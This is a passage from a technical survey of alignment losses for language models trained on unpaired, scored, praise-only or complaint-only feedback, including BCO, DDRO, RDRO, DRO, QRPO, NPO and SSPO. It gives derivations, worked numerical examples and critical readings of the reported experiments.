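| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO scores best in three of the four columns, though the ArenaHard figures have margins of error of about two points. In a separate comparison on HelpSteer2's test prompts, BCO beat DPO with all four models.

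The labels may explain why a binary loss could do better here. Only the top rating counted as good and no pair was tied, so no pair had two good answers. Good answers made up 38.65% of all answers, so about 77% of the pairs had one good and one bad answer, and the other 23% had two bad ones. When both answers are bad, DPO still trains the model to favour the better one, while BCO trains it to make both less likely.

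The comparison with KTO is less informative. The paper reports setting $\lambda_U$, KTO's weight on bad answers, at 1.58 to correct the imbalance, although bad answers were already the majority. Unless this is a misprint, the total weight on good answers was only 40% of the total weight on bad ones, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 100% to 150%.

### When praise and complaints come from different prompts

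Suppose a model writes well and codes badly. Users give it 80 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down for writing, and 20 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down for code. If we draw one thumbs-up answer and one thumbs-down answer at random, 64% of the time the first is writing and the second is code. A classifier can tell those two apart by subject alone. Training on such data may teach the model to avoid its usual way of answering coding questions, including the parts that were fine.

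In the first version of their paper, from April 2024, Jung and colleagues corrected for this by matching the prompts. The standard way to do so is to weight each bad answer by how common its prompt is among the good labels relative to the bad ones:

$$w(x)=\frac{p(x\mid\text{good})}{p(x\mid\text{bad})}$$

A second classifier that predicts the label from the prompt alone can be used to estimate this ratio by Bayes' rule. In the example, a complaint about writing gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a complaint about code gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The 20 complaints about writing then count as 80 and the 80 about code count as 20, which is the same mix as the praise.

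The correction leaves less usable information in the data because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the average. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 100 complaints carry about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones. The correction also gives the least weight to complaints about code, where users are least satisfied. A developer could instead weight the praise to match the complaints, which would focus training on code, but then 20 good programs would carry most of the weight among the positive examples.

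The 2024 version also included experiments that varied the share of prompts that had both good and bad labels. Jung and colleagues' July 2025 version leaves out the correction and those experiments. Its datasets all contain two answers to each prompt, so the prompts for good and bad labels match closely or exactly. Its results therefore don't show how well BCO works on ratings from real users, who may praise one kind of answer and complain about another.

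### Recovering the distribution of approved answers

DDRO, which Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, proposed, starts from how the labelled answers came about. Suppose the reference model writes them all and people approve a share $t$. Let $p^+(y\mid x)$ be the distribution of the approved answers and $p^-(y\mid x)$ that of the rejected ones. Together they make up everything the reference model wrote:

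$$\pi_{\text{ref}}=t\,p^{+}+(1-t)\,p^{-}$$

The aim is a policy equal to $p^+$, which produces answers as often as they occur among the approved ones.

In the running example, suppose people approve A 60% of the time, B 50% and C 25%. The reference model writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so people approve half of all answers and $t=0.5$. A then makes up 60% of approved answers, B 30% and C 10%, which is the policy in the example. Among rejected answers, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

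DDRO estimates a *density ratio*, the probability of an answer under one distribution divided by its probability under another. Here it is $g^*=p^-/p^+$, which is 0.667 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. Dividing the mixture equation by $p^+$ and rearranging expresses this ratio in terms of the reference model. Putting the policy in place of the unknown $p^+$ then gives the policy's own version:

$$g^*=\frac{1}{1-t}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{p^+}-t\right),\qquad g_\pi=\frac{1}{1-t}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-t\right)$$

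The two ratios agree exactly when $\pi=p^+$.

To measure how far apart they are, Higuchi and Suzuki use a *Bregman divergence*. For a strictly convex function $f$, it is the height of $f$ at $g^*$ above the tangent line drawn at $g_\pi$, so it is zero only when the two are equal. With $f(u)=u^2$ it is the squared error. Averaged over approved answers, the divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[f(g^*)-f(g_\pi)-f'(g_\pi)(g^*-g_\pi)\big].$$

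The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so training can ignore it. The unknown $g^*$ remains in one other place, where it multiplies $f'(g_\pi)$. Since $g^*=p^-/p^+$, averaging $f'(g_\pi)\,g^*$ over approved answers is the same as averaging $f'(g_\pi)$ over rejected ones. The loss then contains only quantities that we can calculate from labelled answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[g_\pi f'(g_\pi)-f(g_\pi)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p^-}\big[f'(g_\pi)\big]$$

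Higuchi and Suzuki choose $f(u)=u\log u-(1+u)\log(1+u)$, which turns this into logistic regression. The loss is $\log(1+g_\pi)$ for a good answer and $\log(1+1/g_\pi)$ for a bad one.

Let $s=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. With $t=0.5$, the loss simplifies to $\log\frac{2}{s}$ for a good answer and $\log\frac{2}{2-s}$ for a bad one. In the example, the average loss on good answers plus the average loss on bad answers is 1.386 for the reference model and 1.314 for the approved distribution. If training goes too far and the policy's probabilities reach 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, this total rises to 1.528.

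### What consistency promises

A method is *statistically consistent* if its result approaches the right answer as the data grow without limit. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that DDRO is consistent under its assumptions, without a model of how raters decide. They also show that fitting the Bradley-Terry model, as DPO does, is not always consistent. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. No set of rewards can produce this cycle. The best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, however much data there is.

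DDRO does no better on this example. If each pair is equally common and we label the winner good and the loser bad, A is good half the time, because it wins 70% of its comparisons with B and 30% of those with C. The same is true of B and C. The approved and rejected distributions are therefore identical and equal to the reference model, so DDRO leaves the model unchanged. DDRO can still be consistent, because its target does not include the cycle. DPO also leaves the model unchanged, because it gives all three answers equal rewards.

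The guarantee is also weak for any realistic amount of data. The theorem bounds the expected squared error between the policy's probabilities and the true ones. The bound falls with the square root of the number of labels, but it contains the factor $1/m^2$, where $m$ is the probability of the rarest approved answer. If that answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, $m$ is $8\times10^{-31}$ and $1/m^2$ is about $10^{60}$. A second term, for the model's limits, remains even with unlimited data unless some setting of its parameters reproduces $p^+$. The theorem also assumes that the ratio stays within a bounded interval.

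### Do the assumptions about the data hold?

The mixture equation requires the labelled answers to come from the reference model. They often do in a chat product, if the developer trains the same version that users rated. The experiments don't meet this condition, because Higuchi and Suzuki trained Pythia models and the original 7-billion-parameter Llama on versions of UltraFeedback, whose answers came from other language models.

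Suppose the approval rates in the running example are still 60%, 50% and 25%, but another model wrote the labelled answers, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The share approved is now 39.5%. To make every ratio match, the policy would have to give the three answers probabilities of 0.76, 0.38 and 0.13, which add up to 1.27. Probabilities must add up to 1, so training ends in a compromise. Better-liked answers still gain relative to worse-liked ones, but more data won't bring the policy to the approved distribution.

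DDRO also assumes the same approval rate for every prompt. In the earlier example, the rate is 80% for writing and 20% for code, and a developer who pools the labels would set $t$ to 0.5. The loss is then lowest when each answer's probability equals its probability under the reference model multiplied by twice the answer's approval rate. Over all answers, these probabilities would add up to 1.6 for a writing prompt and 0.4 for a coding prompt, instead of 1.

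Matching the prompts, as in the first version of BCO, would only partly solve this. It would separate the effect of a hard prompt on the loss from that of a bad answer, but $t$ would still be wrong for both kinds of prompt. When people approve only 20% of the code, an approved program can be up to five times as common among approved answers as in the reference model's output. With $t=0.5$, the formula for the ratio allows only a doubling. The assumption is most harmful for rare successes on hard tasks, which are the most valuable feedback.

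### How DDRO performs

Higuchi and Suzuki compared DDRO with KTO and BCO on a version of UltraFeedback with one labelled answer per prompt, and with DPO on a paired version that they split up for DDRO. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, in per cent:

| Test | KTO, unpaired | BCO, unpaired | DDRO, unpaired | DPO, paired | DDRO, split pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32.1 | 33.5 | 33.3 | 32.8 | 33.5 |
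| GSM8K | 5.9 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| MMLU | 28.8 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 32.2 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 17.0 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| AlpacaEval (judged win rate) | 66.4 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 55.6 | 59.7 |

DDRO did about as well as BCO and scored higher than KTO on the first four tests. On AlpacaEval, the only test in which a judge compares whole answers, KTO beat DDRO by 13.6 points. It also won by 13.6 to 15.3 points with the three Pythia models. Higuchi and Suzuki understate this gap when they say that KTO slightly outperforms DDRO. Each loss used the learning rate from its own paper, so KTO's was ten times DDRO's. The higher rate probably moved the KTO models further from their starting points, which may explain both their higher win rate and their lower scores on the other tests.

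DDRO beat DPO on AlpacaEval with all four models, by 4.1 to 8.2 points, and the other differences were below two points. Many of these smaller differences mean little because the Pythia models solved at most about 3% of the GSM8K problems and scored around 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among its four options.

### Why the ratio can diverge

The experiments also used a different loss from the one in the theorem. In early tests, Higuchi and Suzuki saw sudden spikes in the gradient. With $t=0.5$, the loss on a bad answer is $\log\frac{2}{2-s}$, which becomes infinite as the answer reaches twice its original probability. An answer's probability doubles when its log-ratio rises by only about 0.7, and in a long answer that rise may be spread over hundreds of tokens.

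*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related problem with the true ratio, $p^-/p^+$. If nobody approves an answer, $p^+$ is zero and the ratio is infinite. This could be common, because approved and rejected answers may overlap very little.

To stop the spikes, Higuchi and Suzuki applied the function $\log\sigma$ to each answer's loss, which flattens large values. Takahashi and colleagues point out that the consistency guarantee then no longer applies. In the running example with $t=0.5$, the flattened losses are $\log\frac{2}{2+s}$ for a good answer and $\log\frac{2}{4-s}$ for a bad one. Their sum is lowest when A has a probability of about 0.74, B 0.26 and C zero, whereas the approved distribution is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The practical version of DDRO therefore exaggerates people's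 preferences. The penalty on KL divergence doesn't prevent this, because Higuchi and Suzuki leave it out of the gradient.

### Bounding the ratio

Takahashi and colleagues' Relative Density Ratio Optimization (RDRO) avoids the problem by comparing the approved answers with everything the reference model writes. Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}=t\,p^++(1-t)\,p^-$ is at least $t\,p^+$, the *relative density ratio* $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cannot exceed $1/t$. The policy's version of this ratio is $s$, the exponential of the log-ratio.

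The same logistic Bregman divergence now gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log(1+s)]+\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[\log(1+1/s)]$, the loss of a classifier that separates approved answers from the reference model's ordinary output. The mixture equation splits the first average into good and bad answers, which leads to these losses:

$$\text{good: }(1+t)\log(1+s)-\log s,\qquad \text{bad: }(1-t)\log(1+s)$$

There is no $\beta$ in this loss, and the approval rate $t$ determines how far the policy can move. A good label raises the answer's log-probability with weight $1-(1+t)\frac{s}{1+s}$, and a bad label lowers it with weight $(1-t)\frac{s}{1+s}$. In the running example, with $t=0.5$:

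| Answer | Share of good labels | Upward weight per good label | Share of bad labels | Downward weight per bad label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.182 | 0.4 | 0.273 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.3 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.3 | 0.167 |

For each answer, the share times the weight is the same in both directions (0.109 for A, for example), so the pushes cancel and the policy stays at the approved distribution.

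The upward weight reaches zero at $s=1/t$ and turns negative beyond it, so even a thumbs-up lowers the probability of an answer that has become too probable. KTO and BCO never do this. No weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, which prevents a few examples from dominating an update. But an approved answer to which the model assigns a very low probability gets nearly the full weight, so RDRO lacks the protection against mistaken labels that KTO gets from its flat curve.

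The limit on $s$ is also strict. With an approval rate of 39%, an approved answer's log-ratio shouldn't rise above 0.94, however long the answer is. At its usual $\beta$, KTO keeps raising the log-ratios of approved answers far beyond that.

Takahashi and colleagues also prove a convergence bound without the enormous factor $1/m^2$. This is less of an improvement than it seems, because the bound still concerns the squared error in the probabilities of whole answers, which are so small for long answers that even an untrained model has almost no error. The proof also appears to account for a model's flexibility using its probabilities, but the loss depends on those probabilities divided by the reference model's. Using this ratio instead would put a very large factor back into the bound.

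### How RDRO performs

Takahashi and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models on two datasets. One was the version of UltraFeedback with a single labelled answer per prompt. The other, MIX-14K, came from pairs, so every prompt had a good and a bad answer, and DPO could train on the original pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three runs:

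| Model | KTO, UltraFeedback | DDRO, UltraFeedback | RDRO, UltraFeedback | KTO, MIX-14K | DDRO, MIX-14K | RDRO, MIX-14K | DPO, original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3B | 9.9 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.7 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.1 | 16.0 |

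RDRO slightly outperformed DDRO on the unpaired data, and the difference was statistically significant for the two Llama models. On MIX-14K the two were about equal. Training on pairs was clearly better for the Qwen models, but RDRO outperformed DPO for the Llama models.

KTO's poor results with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model call for some caution. All the losses used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, again a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. The UltraFeedback data was also unbalanced, with 6,088 good and 9,644 bad answers. DDRO and RDRO average the two groups separately, but Takahashi and colleagues mention no adjustment to KTO's weights. With default weights, good answers would have had 63% of the total weight of bad ones. After KTO on UltraFeedback, the model scored 19.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 66.8% after KTO on the balanced dataset and 70.1%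 after RDRO on UltraFeedback. The imbalance may therefore have damaged the KTO run.

Training records from the same Llama model support the criticism of DDRO's flattened loss. DDRO greatly changed the log-ratios of good and bad answers, while RDRO changed them less and steadily widened the gap between them. RDRO's gradients were sometimes larger than DDRO's or KTO's, but they didn't explode.

Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the approval rate $t$ probably varies across prompts in both datasets, and suggest estimating it for each prompt with a small additional model. On the unpaired data, they found that RDRO did better than DDRO at every value of $t$ they tried. This helps developers who don't know the approval rate, but it weakens the explanation that RDRO works by recovering the approved distribution. If that explanation were right, a wrong $t$ should hurt, because it changes the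 policy that the loss favours. The bounded weights and the limit on how far the policy can move may matter more. A direct test would use a small set of possible answers with known approval rates, so that researchers could compare the trained policy with the approved distribution.

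## What if the feedback is a score, or only praise, or only complaints?

Binary losses need labels of good or bad, so Jung and colleagues had to convert numerical helpfulness ratings into those labels. A developer with scores can instead fit the model to them directly. Praise or complaints alone contain less information than both together, and training only on complaints can ruin a model if nothing keeps it close to its starting point.

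### What a threshold discards

In the running example, with $\beta=1$ and scores of 1.182, 1 and 0.307, the optimal log-ratios are 0.182 for A, 0 for B and −0.693 for C. If a developer marks every score above 0.9 as good, A and B both get a thumbs-up, and the labels no longer distinguish A, which should become more likely, from B, whose probability should stay the same.

Using a single threshold for all prompts also makes it impossible to tell a bad answer from a hard prompt. Suppose the reference model's three equally likely answers to a writing prompt score 7, 8 and 9, and its three equally likely answers to a coding prompt score 2, 3 and 4. With $\beta=1$, the ideal thresholds are 8.31 for the writing prompt and 3.31 for the coding prompt, so only the best answer to each should become more probable. With a threshold of 5.5 for both, all the writing answers are labelled good and all the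 coding answers bad.

Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models*, accept this loss of information for the sake of simplicity. Their method trains image and video generators. It replaces the ideal threshold for each prompt with one percentile of all the scores, normally the median. If $s$ is the score, $\tau$ the threshold and $\rho$ the log-ratio, the loss on one image is

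$$-\big(1+c\,|s-\tau|\big)\times\begin{cases}\log\sigma(\beta\rho) & \text{if } s\ge\tau\\ \log\sigma(-\beta\rho) & \text{if } s<\tau\end{cases}$$

This is BCO's cross-entropy without the reward shift, multiplied by a confidence weight. With the paper's setting of $c=5$, an image 0.1 from the threshold has a weight of 1.5 and an image 1 away has a weight of 6. The weight restores some of the score information that the threshold discarded, but it only scales the loss. The loss on a good image keeps falling however probable the image becomes, so the score doesn't determine how probable the image should be.

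The median is also lower than the threshold the theory suggests. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the ideal threshold is $1/(2\beta)$, which is the 69th percentile for $\beta=1$ and five standard deviations above the mean for $\beta=0.1$. In practice, though, raising the threshold made results worse. On one set of prompts, the average score from ImageReward, an automatic scorer, was 0.68 with the threshold at the 30th percentile, 0.67 at the median and 0.38 at the 70th percentile. Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of good examples.

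In their main comparison, they turned human comparisons of images into win counts and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them. Their method had the highest average score in all 15 combinations of three prompt sets and five automatic scorers, but its lead over an image version of KTO was small. On one prompt set, the average ImageReward score was 0.760 for their method, 0.737 for the KTO version and 0.138 for the untuned model.

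Some details of the comparison look wrong. Two of the rival methods score exactly the same as the untuned model on two of the prompt sets, so those runs may have failed. The threshold was supposedly the median, with ties counted as good, so at least half the images should have been in the good group, but 237,530 were good and 690,538 were bad. The comparison also used no human judges.

### Learning the baseline for each prompt

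Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, proposed, fits the score directly. A second network, $V(x)$, reads only the prompt and learns to predict the baseline. The loss is half the squared error in the equation for the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\rho(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

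Suppose $V(x)$ starts at 0 in the running example. Before training, every log-ratio is 0, so the errors for A, B and C are 1.182, 1 and 0.307. These are all positive, so the loss pushes up all three answers and $V(x)$. When $V(x)$ reaches 1, the errors are 0.182, 0 and −0.693, so A should rise, B should stay and C should fall. Training stops when the log-ratios match these last three values. If A overshoots, the loss pushes it back down, which KTO never does to a good answer. But the push grows with the error, so a badly wrong score has a large effect.

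Richemond and colleagues prove that the best policy together with $V(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$ is the only solution, provided the data cover every answer the reference model could write. This is because the policy must equal $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-V)/\beta}$ when the error is zero, and only one value of $V$ makes those probabilities sum to one.

The proof doesn't apply when each prompt has only one answer. Setting $V(x)$ to that answer's score then gives zero error without changing the policy, so a value network that memorised its training prompts would give the policy no training signal. The method has to rely on patterns shared across prompts, such as lower scores for code than for writing. The experiments don't isolate this case, because their dataset could contain several scored answers to the same prompt.

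The experiments trained T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, and the language model PaLM 2 judged the answers. DRO beat KTO in 63.4% of comparisons with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger one. KTO had less information, because its labels showed only whether a score was above its batch average, so the result combines the benefit of keeping the scores with the benefit of DRO's loss. Richemond and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ for KTO and chose 5.0, ten times the top of the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, but they report no search over KTO's learning rate.

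Their other tests support using a separate baseline for each prompt. In shorter runs with the smaller model, DRO beat the starting model in 76.6% of comparisons, but in only 72.1% when each batch shared one baseline. Using a single network for both the policy and the baseline reduced the win rate to 55.5%, so the method needs a second network and the memory to train it. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) adds that DRO treats the whole answer as one action, so it can't make good use of scores for individual steps.

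### Replacing scores with ranks

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), from Matrenok and colleagues, uses the same squared error but doesn't need to learn a baseline. It replaces each score with a rank, the share of the reference model's answers to that prompt that score no higher. If the scores are continuous, the ranks of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. $Z(x)$ is then an integral with a known value:

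$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

With $R_q$ for the rank, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R_q(x,y)-\beta\log Z-\beta\rho(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

For $\beta=0.1$, the baseline $\beta\log Z$ is 0.770, which leads to these targets:

| Rank among the reference model's answers | Target log-ratio | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.30 | 10 times |
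| 0.9 | 1.30 | 3.7 times |
| 0.77 | 0 | none |
| 0.5 | −2.70 | 0.067 times |
| 0.1 | −6.70 | 0.0012 times |

An answer should therefore gain probability only if it beats about 77% of the reference model's answers. A smaller $\beta$ raises this cut-off, to the 98th percentile for $\beta=0.003$.

To estimate an answer's rank, the developer generates between 1 and 20 reference answers to each prompt before training, scores them and counts how many the training answer equals or beats. This is far more practical than estimating $Z(x)$ from raw scores, but it means QRPO optimises an answer's rank rather than its raw score. A narrow lead and an enormous lead over the same reference answers therefore count equally.

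Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO and two other losses on pairs, training 225 models with each method. SimPO replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token, and REBEL fits the difference between two scores. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
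| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO did best with Llama and about as well as the best other method with Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, where the score is the share of tests passed, QRPO raised the Llama model's average from 20.9% to 32.7%, while DPO raised it to 30.2%. The comparison leaves out KTO and DRO, so it doesn't show which method for single answers is best.

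The finer detail of the scores can't explain all of QRPO's lead. On Magpie-Air it used one reference answer per prompt, so every estimated rank was either 0 or 1. QRPO was effectively training on binary labels, but each label came from comparing an answer with the reference model's own answer to the same prompt. An answer to a hard prompt therefore wasn't automatically labelled bad, the way it would be under a single threshold for all prompts. QRPO's fixed targets may also have helped.

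There is better evidence that the size of the scores affects length bias. The reward model had been trained not to favour long answers. The implied reward still rose with an answer's length after training with DPO or SimPO, which used only the order of the scores. It showed no such trend after training with QRPO or REBEL, which used the scores more directly.

### Only praise

With only good examples and a small $\beta$, KTO behaves much like supervised fine-tuning, which raises the log-probability of every good answer with a weight of 1. KTO's weight is $\beta\,\sigma(1-\sigma)$. At $\beta=0.1$, this is 0.025 for an answer at the reference point and 0.020 for one whose log-ratio is 10 higher. These weights are small but nearly equal, and the AdamW optimiser largely cancels a constant factor because it rescales updates by the recent size of the gradient. At $\beta=0.5$ the two methods differ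 more, because an answer 10 above the reference point gets less than 3% of the peak weight, so KTO almost stops reinforcing it.

*Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) treats approval as an event with some probability and derives a policy that makes approval more likely. Imitating praised answers has the same target as DDRO, the distribution of approved answers, which is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the running example.

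Plain imitation of the approved answers reaches this target without complaints or density ratios, provided the reference model wrote the answers and there are enough of them. A developer can then make the new policy the reference model, collect fresh labels and repeat. A second round with the same approval rates would give 0.67, 0.28 and 0.05.

In practice there may be too few good examples. When Matrenok and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama model on only the correct LeetCode solutions, its average pass rate fell from 20.9% to 18.8%. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested a robot that stacks objects, using 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad. They labelled actions from the first 40,000 attempts as good or bad. Imitating everything earned an average reward of 24, and imitating only the good actions earned 27. Imitating everything while penalising the bad actions earned 77, and adding the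 good labels raised this to 93. They acknowledge building the dataset to make the effect strong.

### Only complaints

Gradient ascent, the obvious way to learn from a complaint, reverses supervised fine-tuning by lowering the log-probability of the bad answer. It has no natural stopping point, because log-probability has no lower bound and the weight on a bad answer stays at 1 even when the model has practically no chance of writing it. The probability removed from that answer shifts to others, but the complaint contains no information about which ones should receive it. Since the same parameters produce all the model's text, continued training eventually damages answers that nobody complained about.

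Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied this collapse in *unlearning*, where a developer tries to make a model forget part of its training data. Their loss, NPO, is the DPO loss with the preferred answer left out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\rho)\big]$$

NPO weights a bad answer by $2\sigma(\beta\rho)$. The weight starts at 1, as in gradient ascent, but with $\beta=0.1$ it falls to 0.24 at a log-ratio $\rho$ of −20 and to 0.005 at −60. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 at any fixed log-ratio, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

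As a rough illustration, suppose each training step lowers the log-ratio by 0.1 times the weight. With gradient ascent, the log-ratio reaches −100 after 1,000 steps and −1,000 after 10,000. With NPO, it reaches only −29 and −53. Zhang and colleagues prove the same pattern for a simple logistic model, in which gradient ascent moves away from its starting point at a constant speed and NPO only logarithmically.

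*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits NPO's stability to the lower bound on its loss. The gradient fades as the loss approaches this bound, which slows the drift. But the loss reaches the bound only when the answer's probability is zero, so the drift never stops completely.

The main experiments used TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters was first trained on all the authors and then trained to forget some of them. A statistical test compared it with a model that had never seen those authors. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed the test. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors passed and kept most of the model's general ability. KTO failed at 10%. Models trained with gradient ascent often produced repeated words or gibberish.

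After NPO with the extra training, the model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with the wrong facts. That is a good result for unlearning, but a user who complained about a wrong answer would not want another wrong answer. The best version also relied on the extra training, so it didn't learn from negative examples alone.

An anchor to the reference model can give the loss an end point. Abdolmaleki and colleagues lower the log-probability of bad answers and add a penalty, $\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. (They call the constant $\beta$.) This divergence averages over the reference model's answers, so it grows without limit if the policy abandons any of them. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\kappa\,\pi_{\text{ref}}-p^-$, where $p^-$ is its share of the rejected answers. In the running example those shares are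 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

| $\kappa$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no solution | no solution | no solution |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

With $\kappa=1$, the penalty is too weak to stop C's probability from falling, and the loss decreases forever. With $\kappa=2$, complaints alone lead to exactly the same policy as praise alone. The correct $\kappa$ is one divided by the share of answers that people reject. That share is one half here, so $\kappa$ should be 2.

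A single $\kappa$ therefore can't suit every prompt, just as a single approval rate couldn't in DDRO. If people reject 20% of writing and 80% of code, the right values of $\kappa$ are 5 for writing and 1.25 for code. With $\kappa=2$ for both, the loss would train the model to stop producing any piece of writing that more than 40% of people reject, even if most people like it.

The experiments fit this account. On simulated control tasks with half the actions labelled bad, learning from rejections alone needed a $\kappa$ above 1. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma language model also learned from rejections alone when the anchor was strong enough, though it learned faster from both kinds of label. This was easier than learning from a log of old complaints, because the model kept writing new answers and a reward model labelled the worse half of them bad. The penalty also requires a good estimate of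 the KL divergence, which was computed here over every possible next token.

### Provisional labels for unlabelled answers

Many collections of answers have no feedback. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSPO, a method that combines a large unlabelled collection with a small set of pairs. The reward is the model's average log-probability per token, times a constant. SSPO estimates how this reward is distributed among the winners and among the losers of the pairs, then picks the threshold that would misclassify the fewest winners and losers. It treats unlabelled answers above the threshold as good and those below it as bad. If the two distributions were normal and their means were two standard deviations apart, the best threshold would be halfway between them and would mislabel 16% of answers.

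SSPO updates the threshold and the labels as the model changes. The early labels are unreliable, so the loss at first depends almost entirely on the pairs, then gives more weight to the unlabelled answers.

Mistral 7B trained with SSPO on 611 pairs from UltraFeedback and 20,786 unlabelled answers from UltraChat, a supervised fine-tuning dataset, reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The best other method reached 18.2% with the same pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. SSPO's advantage was less consistent for Llama 3 8B. With 611 pairs, SSPO scored 14.8% and one other method scored 14.9%. With ten times as many pairs, SSPO scored 20.7% and KTO, the best other method, scored 16.7%.

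These results don't show how much the provisional labels contribute. The UltraChat answers were mostly meant as good examples, so training the model to imitate all of them alongside the pairs might have produced much of the gain. None of the other methods in the main comparison did that. The method also risks circularity, because the model's own probabilities determine which answers count as good, and training then makes those answers more probable.

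A small test with artificial data raises the same doubt. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest, then swapped the winner and loser in half the pairs. Those labels carry no information about which word is better, yet SSPO's accuracy was 75.7% with ten pairs and fell to 56.3% with 100. The correct preference must have come from the unlabelled words or from the model's existing tendencies, and adding more labels weakened it.

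## How can a ranking be treated as a series of choices?

The usual assumption about how people rank answers is the Plackett-Luce model. In this model, the rater picks the best answer from the list, removes it, picks the best of those remaining, and continues until one is left. Losses for single answers have to estimate, learn or fix a baseline for each prompt, but a ranking needs no separate baseline because all its answers belong to the same prompt, as in a pair.

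At each step, the chance of picking an answer is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the answers still on the list. For a ranking of $K$ answers, from $y_1$ (the best) to $y_K$ (the worst), the steps multiply to

$$P(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

When there are only two answers, there is one choice to make and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. For longer lists, the ranking model also assumes that the odds between two answers don't depend on the other answers on the list, which is doubtful when some are near-duplicates.

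### From the choices to a loss

To get a loss, we replace each reward with the optimal policy's log-ratio, as in DPO. Since $r=\beta\rho+\beta\log Z(x)$, where $\rho$ is the log-ratio, every exponential becomes $Z(x)^{\beta}e^{\beta\rho}$. The factor $Z(x)^{\beta}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels at each stage. Rafailov and colleagues note that DPO extends to rankings in this way, and prove under mild assumptions that log-ratios can represent any reward function in the Plackett-Luce model, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Writing $\rho_k$ for the log-ratio of $y_k$, the ranking form of DPO is

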